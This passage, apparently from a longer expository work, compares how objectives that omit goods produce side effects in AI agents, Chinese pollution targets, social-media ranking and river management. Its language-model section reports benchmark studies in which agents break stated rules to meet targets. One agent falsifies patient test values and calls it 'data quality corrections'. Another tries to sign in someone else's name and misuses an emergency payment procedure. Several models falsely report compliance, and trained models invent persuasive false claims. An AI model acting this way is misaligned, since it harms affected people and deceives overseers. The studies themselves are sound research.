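The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Destroying a pattern tends to change how well the agent can achieve even a randomly chosen goal, so the penalty discourages destruction without anyone having to list the patterns worth keeping. In the tests, agents with the penalty completed their tasks with modest overhead and avoided many of the side effects. A large enough task reward can still outweigh the penalty, since the penalty is not a constraint.

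Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether more capable agents do more damage under a flawed reward. They tested nine such rewards in four simulated settings and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing the size of their neural networks. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward but lower on the true goal. One traffic simulation rewarded average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The larger networks learned to hold some cars still so that the others could drive faster, which made the average journey much longer. In some cases true performance dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

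### When a language model's instructions say nothing

The agents in those experiments learned what to do only from their reward. A language model has also learned from human writing and from training on what people approve of, so goods missing from its instructions may still influence its choices.

In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested this with 22 decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another avoided the harm. The harm could fall on people, living systems or the AI system itself. Each decision appeared in six wordings of increasing pressure. The table shows how often three models chose the harmful option. One is a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the other two are versions of it that received extra training on documents about outcomes that benefit people and nature together.

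| Wording | Original model | Lightest extra training | Heaviest extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Target is the sole metric | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat to decommission the model | 14% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 23% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% | 5% | 32% |

Adding a performance target did no harm on its own. Most of the damage came from instructing the model to disregard everything else, which is closer to giving a good zero weight than to omitting it. The first result depends on the format, though, because the model had to choose almost immediately. When it could write a short explanation first, it chose the harmful option in 18% of cases under neutral wording and 91% under maximum pressure. About half of those explanations exceeded the length limit, so the researchers had to force a choice.

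The extra training helped a great deal, but more of it helped less. Northen and Wang advise caution about comparing absolute scores, because updating one software library shifted the original model's overall score by 0.054, and the best and worst trained versions differ by only 0.082. Each result also comes from a single run.

A similar test of 21 models available online produced overall scores from zero to 0.93. The score is roughly the average rate of harmful choices across the six wordings. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero, but Claude models had helped write the test, which may have favoured them.

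### Told to be truthful, rewarded for winning

Some experiments include the unpriced good as a rule in the instructions but reward something else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to remain truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose the one they preferred.

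One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. A third language model then checked the messages for false or misleading claims. In the table, "gain" is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | False claims before training | Rejection fine-tuning: gain, then false claims | Text feedback: gain, then false claims |
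|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | +0.1, 1.4% | +0.5, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | +6.3, 2.4% | +5.9, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | +2.4, 7.0% | +3.0, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | +4.2, 6.4% | +4.9, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | +5.4, 4.0% | +7.5, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | +2.8, 6.6% | +2.4, 5.5% |

False claims became more common in every row but the last. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The audience could not check such details, so the model was not penalised for inventing persuasive ones.

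The size of the gain does not reliably predict the loss of truthfulness. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate and hardly sold any better, while Llama's sold much better with only slightly more false claims. On social media, Llama became both more popular and more accurate, so higher engagement does not always mean lower accuracy. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training runs. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row.

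The gain in sales carried over to human participants, who preferred the pitches from Llama trained with text feedback in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not run a similar test with voters or social media users, and larger models may behave differently.

### A performance target and rules in words

El and Zou changed the models through training. More often, a company gives a finished model a target and writes the rules into its instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 tasks of this kind, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug trials. The agent can read and change files, and the checks on its work have loopholes.

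In one task, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. It must follow the medical criteria and invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 on file have the required test result of 10.0 or below. The other 25 have results of 10.5. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated those 25 results as possible data entry errors, replaced them with invented lower values and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections".

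A panel of four language models judged whether each run contained a deliberate violation. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, and Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. At least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of cases, so the ranking does not depend much on any one judge.

Each task came in two versions. One ordered the agent to reach the target, while the other only mentioned that reaching it would be good. The average violation rate was about 33% with the order and 29% without it, so softer wording made little difference. Because both versions included a target, the comparison cannot show how often the agents would have broken the rules without one.

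Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, varied the pressure to finish and where the rule appears. They invented seven organisations with staff, documents and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which the agent cannot finish the job without breaking a rule. In some runs the user states the rule in the request, and in others the request points to an internal document containing the same rule. To add pressure, they told the agent to complete the job and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule.

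| Where the rule appears | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of cases where agents under pressure violated a document rule, its text had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such cases sampled, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal.

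In one scenario, a research grant needs two signatures and has only one. An emergency procedure allows payment without the second signature, but only to resend money that a bank has returned. Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in an authorised person's name, which the payment tool rejected. It then stopped and reported the problem. After a second reminder, it noted what the emergency procedure was for and used it anyway. When the user had stated the rule in the request, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

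The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in about 6% or fewer. These rates apply only where the task and the rule conflict, which may be uncommon in ordinary office work. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and each model attempted each task once per condition.

Agents' own reports of compliance are unreliable. In a sample of 20 violations by Gemma 4 26B, 12 of the final reports contained false claims of compliance. Lee and colleagues therefore counted violations with a program that checked whether the protected item had changed.

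### Rules that the agent cannot break

In the reservoir examples, the optimiser searches only among divisions that meet the floor. These written rules don't limit a language model's options in that way. The model reads a rule as text, alongside its target and the user's wishes, and can still take a forbidden action.

*ReguSim* (2026) simulates share trading under Chinese market rules. In one condition, the agents' instructions contained the rules but the simulated exchange did not enforce them. A strict exchange would have rejected 24.5% of the orders, and trading activity rose from 31.6% to 38.0%.

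Not all of the rule violations were disobedience. One rule forbids selling shares on the day they are bought, but in one recorded case the agent's instructions did not list that day's purchases. An exchange that keeps its own records can enforce such a rule even when the trader lacks the information to follow it.

A built-in constraint blocks only the actions it covers. In the grant scenario, the payment tool prevented the forged signature but left the emergency procedure open to anyone who gave a reason. A tool that checked whether a bank had returned the money would have closed that route too, but someone has to foresee a route before they can write a check for it.

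Agents also tend to go right up to a limit, as the theory of floors predicts. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes trading agents that were allowed to keep at most 15% of their assets in any one holding. One bought a position of exactly 15%, and price movements then pushed its holdings of two cryptocurrencies to 15.10% and 15.43%, so it had to sell some of each. It later sized another purchase to the full cap as if it owned none of that asset. These are a few selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The equivalent for a river would be an operator who releases exactly the minimum flow and falls short whenever evaporation is higher than expected.

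How often an agent respects a limit can also depend as much on the set-up as on the model. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated markets. Violations of a position limit ranged from 2% to 94% in one setting, while no model violated it in another.

### Giving the good weight in the reward

A designer can also fine agents for violations. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents run a simulated business and pay a fine whenever they trade without a required approval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650, or about $2,280 per violation in both cases. The models that ran their businesses best also tended to break the fewest rules. This suggests that many violations were mistakes, since a profit-maximiser would accept a fine only when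 the trade earned more than the fine. The figures compare models rather than levels of fine, so they do not measure how much the fines deterred violations.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) found that an agent can neglect a good even when this lowers its own score. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks lasting 100 steps, and after every step told the models their reward for each goal separately. In one task, the agent divides up to 10 units per step between two totals. The rewards are logarithmic, so returns diminish, and a separate penalty discourages imbalance.

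In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with sensible splits, such as 5 and 5. By the eleventh step it was giving everything to the first total, and it did so until the end. The totals rose from 110 and 120 to 1,076 and 154. An even split would have left both at 615. Under the task's formula, the agent earned about 254 points from the two totals when it could have earned about 337, and it also incurred a growing penalty for imbalance.

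Another task was to keep two quantities close to a target of 100, like a body regulating its temperature and blood sugar. Both models could manage a single quantity, but with two they sometimes controlled one and let the other get far out of range. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept adding larger and larger amounts to a quantity that was already far too high, until it was more than 10,000 above its target.

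This failure differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where neglecting a good raises the score. An efficient optimiser with these rewards would have kept the balance. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that the models had begun to copy their own recent actions. Telling the models to balance the two totals improved the results, but one run of GPT-4o mini still finished at 125 and 1,105. The study covers ten runs per model and presents selected examples without overall failure rates. Some runs went well throughout, and newer models may do better.

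Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, compared instructions with payoffs on a simulated river based on the Amu Darya in Central Asia. In the simulation, nine farming households share the river, which ends in a lake with fish. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. They draw water in turn, starting upstream, and the water each household takes leaves less for the farms below it and for the fish.

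In some versions, language models played the farmers, with instructions to be selfish, balanced or altruistic. Other versions used a program that calculates each farmer's best response to a neighbour, with or without a Pigouvian tax on irrigation. The table gives the wealth of the poorest household after 100 years and how much of the time households managed to both farm and fish.

| Who decides | Poorest household's wealth | Both farming and fishing |
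|---|---|---|
| Language models told to be selfish | −7,133 to −1,215 | 0% to 3% |
| Language models told to be altruistic | −2,250 to −970 | 2% to 10% |
| Calculated choices, no tax | −246 | 6% |
| Calculated choices, tax of 0.25 | 4,042 | 100% |

The ranges cover three language models. With all three, asking for altruism reduced the poorest household's debt but never eliminated it. In a second version, which presented the situation as a formal game, two models did better with altruistic instructions and the third did worse.

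Shi and colleagues conclude that prompts shape behaviour less effectively than payoffs do. The table supports this only in part, because the taxed farmers were not language models. Even without a tax, the calculated choices left the poorest household better off than any of the prompts did, so some of the difference comes from the method of choosing. The last two rows provide the fair test because only the tax differs between them. The tax turned the poorest household's small debt into a large surplus and raised the richest household's wealth from 3,310 to 4,620. A tax four times as high left both slightly poorer than the lower tax did, with 3,950 for the poorest and 4,550 for the richest.

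## Statistical studies of officials and online platforms

Researchers cannot randomly assign promotion targets to Chinese provinces, so they study how officials respond to targets that changed on a known date or covered some places but not their neighbours. Online platforms allow better evidence because researchers can rank the same posts in different ways and sometimes assign users to the rankings at random.

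### One pollutant enters the targets

For decades, China's central government judged local officials for promotion mainly on economic growth. Factories near where a river leaves a province added to that province's output, while the next province downstream bore most of the pollution damage. Under the Five-Year Plan that began in 2006, officials also had to reduce *chemical oxygen demand* (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the organic matter in water. Higher COD means dirtier water. Officials who missed the target risked demerits or dismissal.

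*Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015) compared monitoring stations on provincial borders with stations inside provinces. It used *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change at interior stations from the change at border stations. A national trend such as cleaner technology should affect both and cancel out. The remainder measures the target's effect only if nothing else changed at the borders at the same time, and it leaves out whatever the target achieved inside provinces.

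The American Economic Association's summary, *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), reports that border stations averaged 12.6 milligrams of COD per litre before the change, about 70% more than interior stations. COD then fell nationwide, but it fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders, closing roughly two-fifths of the original gap. The effect was much greater where provincial leaders were young and had more of their careers ahead of them.

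Petroleum, mercury and phenol do more harm to health than COD, but the targets did not include them. None of them improved significantly at the borders.

An earlier version of the paper, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013), reports averages for all 499 stations. Between 2004 and 2010, average COD fell by 45%, from 8.76 to 4.82, while petroleum, an untargeted pollutant, fell by about 65%, from 0.17 to 0.06. These averages cannot show why petroleum fell. The finding is therefore limited to borders, where officials made an extra effort to reduce COD but no detectable extra effort to reduce the other pollutants.

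Some of that effort moved pollution rather than preventing it. Local governments in China control which industries may use which land. Paper mills produce roughly 2.5% of industrial output but about a third of industrial COD. After the reform, new mills tended to open further from border stations, while no such shift appeared around interior stations. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, by Chen, Kahn and colleagues, found that uneven regulation pushed industry up the Yangtze, where its pollution did more damage to places downstream.

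### Above and below a monitoring station

A river monitoring station can detect only the pollution that flows past it, so waste from a factory just downstream never affects the reading. An official who wants good readings therefore has a reason to control factories just upstream but not those just downstream.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) used this to study 161 stations. Its method, *regression discontinuity*, compares cases that fall just either side of a dividing line and should otherwise be alike. Engineers had mostly chosen the sites for hydrological reasons, before the readings affected anyone's career. The researchers also checked that factories on the two sides had similar output, workforces and profits before 2003. In that year, the central government set explicit water quality goals for the stations and began to link promotion to the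 readings.

The study measured each firm's *total factor productivity*, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. Each row of the table covers either a case where the target should matter or one where it should not.

| Comparison | Productivity just upstream, relative to just downstream |
|---|---|
| Polluting industries, same industry and station | 24% to 25% lower |
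| Polluting industries, change within the same firms after 2003 | 19% lower |
| Polluting industries, 2000 to 2002 | About the same |
| Non-polluting industries | About the same |
| Polluting industries, city leader near or past the age limit for promotion | Small, insignificant difference |

Any other explanation for the gap would have to apply only to polluting firms, begin in 2003 and depend on the age of the city's leader. With looser controls for industry, the estimated gap is somewhat larger, at 29% to 32%.

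Upstream factories also emitted 52% to 57% less COD. On average, they had one more wastewater treatment system and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. Treatment equipment counts as capital but makes nothing to sell, which is the main reason productivity was lower. The productivity figure omits clean water, so it measures the cost of the clean-up but not whether it was worthwhile.

The productivity gap came from factories within about five kilometres upstream of a station, which shows that officials enforced the rules there. Pollution from factories further upstream mostly disperses before it reaches the instruments, and officials seem to have left those factories alone. Upstream firms paid more in waste discharge fees than downstream firms, although they discharged less. People living just downstream of a station got much less protection than people living just upstream, solely because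 of where the station was.

The comparison does not prove that downstream factories became dirtier. He and colleagues found no significant effect of upstream regulation on downstream firms' productivity, so those firms may have carried on as before.

Upstream factories also released less ammonia per unit of output, although the target largely left ammonia out. Nearly half of the firms reported no ammonia figures, so this estimate is imprecise. A system built to remove COD may well remove some ammonia too. Emissions of the air pollutants sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not differ between the two sides. In both studies, a target reduced the pollutant it covered in the places where a station could measure it. Other pollutants sometimes fell as a side effect, as Wang and Huang's model of correlated qualities would predict, but there is little sign that officials tried to reduce them.

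### What officials gave up

Economic growth dominated the assessment of Chinese city mayors and Party secretaries until late 2005, when the central government made cuts in sulphur dioxide the main criterion. Growth still counted, so officials had to trade one against the other. In *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, Chen, Li and Lu (2018) used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that the change significantly reduced emissions. They describe slower economic growth as a consequence of the policy.

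He and colleagues estimate the same trade-off for water. In their results, cutting COD by 10% lowers productivity in polluting industries by an estimated 3.4% to 3.8%, or by 2.1% to 2.3% if they use only changes within the same firms. Even the lower estimates imply a loss of more than 800 billion yuan in industrial output between 2000 and 2007. The estimate resembles a shadow price, but it is an average over a large cut rather than the cost of the last unit. It also relies on applying results from factories near monitoring stations to the whole country.

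A minimum standard, unlike a target that always rewards further improvement, does not reward officials for exceeding it. Cao, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives*, studied Chinese cities whose officials had to meet a minimum standard for air quality and also had strong incentives for growth. In cities that were certain to meet the standard well before the deadline, air quality became significantly worse from that point, as theory predicts for a minimum standard.

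The same study found that when a city was certain to miss its standard, its air tended to improve, which a simple floor would not predict. Perhaps officials expected a lighter penalty for a near miss. The improvement was weaker in cities under more pressure to grow.

### Cleaner rivers or altered readings

Officials can also meet a target by falsifying the measurements. This could produce the pattern at provincial borders even if the water got no cleaner, since a dishonest official would have a reason to alter COD readings but not petroleum readings. Kahn and colleagues answer that the central government runs the stations and has no motive to change only the border readings. This is a good argument that the central government did not alter the data, but a weaker argument against falsification if local officials could interfere.

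There is some evidence that officials could influence the readings. He and colleagues compared manual stations, where technicians carry out the tests, with automatic ones, which send their results straight to the central government. The productivity gap was significantly larger around the automatic stations, probably because officials put less pressure on factories near manual stations, where they could influence the readings instead.

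However, there was also a gap around manual stations, so officials did not rely on falsification alone. The study's main results do not use station readings. Its productivity figures come from firms' accounts, and its emissions figures from a separate survey of polluters. Firms have little reason to lie in that survey, because the law forbids regulators to punish them based on it. False readings would also not explain why new paper mills opened further from the borders.

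Two untargeted measures help check the border results, because nobody had a reason to falsify them. Organic waste uses up oxygen, so if COD really fell, dissolved oxygen should have risen and biochemical oxygen demand, a measure similar to COD, should have fallen. In the 2013 version by Kahn and colleagues, dissolved oxygen did rise significantly more at border stations. They interpret this as worse pollution, but more oxygen normally means cleaner water. Biochemical oxygen demand did not fall significantly more at the borders. Some of the clean-up was almost certainly real, but the extra fall of 2 milligrams may overstate it.

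### Ranking by engagement or by stated wishes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's hypothetical website counted engagement and left out well-being. In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm similarly chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Because each user rated both lists at the same time, differences between users cannot explain the results. The chronological list also shows what users would see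 from the accounts they chose to follow, without the algorithm.

The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological list. The unit is the standard deviation of ratings within the chronological list, a measure of how much they vary.

| What users rated | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
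| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

People often engage with things they want to see, and across all topics, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections to the chronological list. Engagement and users' wishes conflicted on politics, where the algorithm selected angrier tweets that users wanted less than the chronological ones.

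Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each user from the same roughly twenty tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and listed the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement ranking, this list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political groups, and made readers happier.

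The drawback of ranking tweets by users' wishes is that it protected users from criticism more than it reduced hostility. The list was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the opposing side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' views of their opponents were not significantly better than after the engagement ranking. The objective now included each user's wishes but still omitted the interests of the people under attack.

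Many tweets had equal scores, and the first version broke ties at random. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side. This suggests that platforms could give some weight to a social good without overriding what users want. However, this was a simulation, and nobody used the new lists. Engagement had also selected about half of the tweets in them, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might get quite different results.

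Some of the anger may come from how the algorithm weights different kinds of engagement. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) describes later research on the platform, by then called X. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with users' stated values. Replies make up less than 7% of interactions, but the algorithm gives them much more weight than likes, and people often reply to posts that infuriate them.

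### Field trials of other rankings

The users in that audit only rated tweets, but other researchers have changed what people see for weeks or months. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. This trial showed side effects on real users' opinions, whereas El and Zou had trained models to win over simulated audiences.

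Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a trial on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second ranked them by time, and the third reduced the influence of the most prolific users and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

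Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The third feed was designed to contain less toxic content than the engagement feed, and it did. The more informative result is that its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed did. The engagement feed made people see their network as more hostile, but did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. The findings are limited by Bluesky's left-leaning user base and the study's short length of eight weeks.

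A larger and longer trial produced more mixed results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- one moved compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up
- one did the same and also moved insults and outrage down
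- one replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one replaced political and social posts with posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value
- one added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a very small change, though it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term rise in the United States. The evidence is also not conclusive, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and this result only just meets the usual standard of significance. However, the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction, which supports the result.

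Only the ranking that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had significant effects on their own. The ranking based on agreement between the parties did not. Adding news was mainly meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, but it did not do so significantly, so a ranking can show people more of something without producing the benefit its designers intended.

Goods that the rankings did not directly promote mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse. The trial found no effect on well-being or on support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankings may have replaced posts that users valued. However, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

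Time on Facebook fell by only 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The rise on X suggests that its existing ranking was not on the Pareto front between hostility and use, much as Conowingo's release rule left room to improve several goods at once. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no significant differences between participants who stayed and those who dropped out.

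Giving weight to quality may even benefit a platform in the long run. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures. After two years, these users were less active than others. Quality measures tend to lower the engagement that a ranking model predicts, so a company that looks only at short-term engagement could remove measures that keep its users coming back.

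Changing a few recommendations without changing the objective is risky. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, because the recommender adapted to the changes.

None of these trials shows what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking and the people who write posts adapted to it. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to grow as journalists and politicians write more constructively to reach a larger audience. But writers might also learn which phrases a program scores as compassionate and add them to otherwise unchanged attacks, much like altering the reading at a monitoring station.

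## Case reports from rivers and lakes

Disputes over water can last for decades, long enough for a good to decline, for someone to attempt a repair, and for the repair to face conditions its designers did not expect. The five cases below are famous because the damage was severe or the remedy was unusual. They are a biased sample, because few people write about dams that left their rivers in reasonable condition.

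### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, on the border of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, has no outlet, so its size depends on whether inflow, mostly from the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers, keeps up with evaporation. The Soviet government wanted the rivers' water for cotton. EBSCO's *Aral Sea desiccation* dates the policy to 1918 and describes it as an economic decision.

Irrigated land in the Aral Sea basin grew from about 3 million hectares in 1900 to 5 million in 1960, with no measurable fall in the flow reaching the sea. Smaller spring floods meant that less water spread over the deltas and evaporated, and drains returned some of the irrigation water to the rivers. After 1960, these savings no longer offset the water that farms took. By 1980 the irrigated area had grown to nearly 6.5 million hectares, and inflow fell from an average of about 56 cubic kilometres a year before 1960 to about 4 in the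 1980s. Anyone who judged the risk from the record before 1960 would have expected little harm from further expansion.

The Aral Sea shrank by about three-quarters, from 67,500 square kilometres in 1960 to 17,382 in 2006. As it shrank, it became too salty for its native fish, and commercial fishing ended in the early 1980s. The fishery had once employed some 40,000 people, according to the blog Brilliant Maps, and trappers in the deltas had sold as many as 500,000 muskrat pelts a year. In *The Aral Sea*, Micklin attributes the drying overwhelmingly to expanded irrigation.

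Accounts differ on whether the planners overlooked the sea or knowingly gave it up. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes a philosophy of rebuilding nature for human use without regard for the environmental consequences. But according to National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*, Soviet experts thought the sea was worth sacrificing to make the desert bloom. In the second account, the planners valued the sea, but less than cotton. If both values were constant per unit of water, sending all the water to cotton would have maximised the total value.

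The Aral Sea case also complicates Pigou's account of externalities. The Soviet state owned the farms, the canals and the fishing fleet, so it bore the fishery's losses as well as receiving the cotton. Its planners still put cotton ahead of the sea. Pigou looked to the state to correct for goods the market leaves out, but a state can leave the same goods out of its own objective.

The shrinking Aral Sea split in the late 1980s into a small northern lake, fed by the Syr Darya, and a much larger southern one. Water from the northern lake kept draining south, where it spread out and evaporated. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam across the channel between the two lakes, with money from the World Bank. The northern lake rose by about two metres within a year, its water became less salty, and freshwater fish and fishing crews returned.

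The dam succeeded without requiring anyone to grow less cotton, because the Syr Darya still carried enough water to sustain a small lake, though not the whole sea. The southern lake did not benefit, and its eastern part dried out completely in 2014.

### Hells Canyon and the break-even value

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. By the late 1960s it had three hydroelectric dams at its upstream end, and power companies wanted to build another farther downstream. They aimed to produce electricity at the lowest cost, and an undammed canyon added nothing to that objective.

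*Hells Canyon Case*, an earlier study by the economists Krutilla and Eckstein, described the services of a Hells Canyon project as mostly marketable, and the rest as something conventional methods could value. That was reasonable for comparing one set of dams with another, but it left out what people would lose if the river became a reservoir. In 1967 the US Supreme Court told the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, to consider whether anyone should build another dam there.

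Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, offered a way to decide whether to dam the canyon without fully valuing it. They first calculated the dam's net benefit from market prices, chiefly the savings compared with generating the same electricity elsewhere. They then calculated the *break-even value*, which is how much the undammed canyon would have to be worth in its first year to match that benefit. If the canyon is clearly worth more than this, the case against the dam doesn't require an exact valuation.

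Two trends lower the break-even value. A dam's technology stays much the same once it is built, while other power stations get cheaper, so the dam saves less money each year. The canyon also becomes more valuable, because more people want to visit wild places and nobody can make another one.

Suppose a dam saves $1.6 million a year after all its costs, and the planner discounts future benefits at 8% a year (both figures are invented).

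- If the saving stays constant for ever, it is worth 1.6/0.08 = $20 million today. A canyon whose value also stays constant has to be worth $1.6 million a year to match it.
- If the canyon's value grows by 5% a year, each dollar of first-year value is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or about $33, today. The canyon now needs a first-year value of only $600,000.
- If the dam's saving also shrinks by 2% a year, it is worth 1.6/(0.08 + 0.02) = $16 million today, and the break-even value falls to $480,000.

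For the real dam, Fisher and his colleagues found, on assumptions they thought reasonable, that the canyon had to be worth about $80,000 in its first year to justify preserving it. In *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) estimated that the dam would destroy or spoil boating, fishing, hunting and other recreation worth about $900,000 a year. Even a tenth of that estimate would have exceeded the $80,000 needed.

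The estimate also left out what the canyon meant to people who would never visit. This does not weaken the conclusion, because any omitted benefit of the canyon would only strengthen the case against the dam. But if recreation had come to $50,000, the calculation would not have justified building the dam, because the omitted benefits might have made up the difference.

The growth rate is the weak point of this analysis. In the invented example, the two trends together cut the break-even value by 70%. If the canyon's value grew forever at 8% or more, even one dollar of first-year value would outweigh the benefits of any dam. Fisher and colleagues avoided this absurd result by assuming growth would slow as the canyon became crowded and public interest levelled off, but they still had to guess when the slowdown would happen.

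Congress settled the matter in 1975 by creating a national recreation area and banning further dams in that stretch. The economists' figures were part of a long public argument, and nobody can say whether Congress would have acted differently without them. The method would not have helped to run an existing dam, because it compares two options and an operator has to choose a flow for every hour.

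### Mono Lake and the public trust

Mono Lake is a salt lake east of California's Sierra Nevada. Its brine shrimp and flies feed large numbers of migratory birds. In 1940 the state authorised Los Angeles to divert four of the lake's tributaries for drinking water and electricity. State officials regretted the damage this would do to the scenery, but they believed the law gave them no power to refuse water for household use.

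*The Economics of Managing Mono Lake* (Ring, 2026) reports that Los Angeles took an average of 80,000 to 100,000 acre-feet of water a year (100 to 120 million cubic metres) and left the lower reaches of some streams dry. California's State Water Board, which regulates water rights, says these diversions lowered Mono Lake by 45 feet between 1941 and 1982.

The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued in 1979 under the *public trust doctrine*, an old legal principle that the state holds navigable waters in trust for the public. In 1983 the California Supreme Court ruled that the doctrine also covered streams feeding a navigable lake. The state had to consider the harm a diversion would do to the lake, and avoid or minimise it whenever feasible. The state could also revise water rights it had already granted. No planner in 1940 had weighed the lake against the city's demand,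 and the ruling allowed the state to do so more than forty years later.

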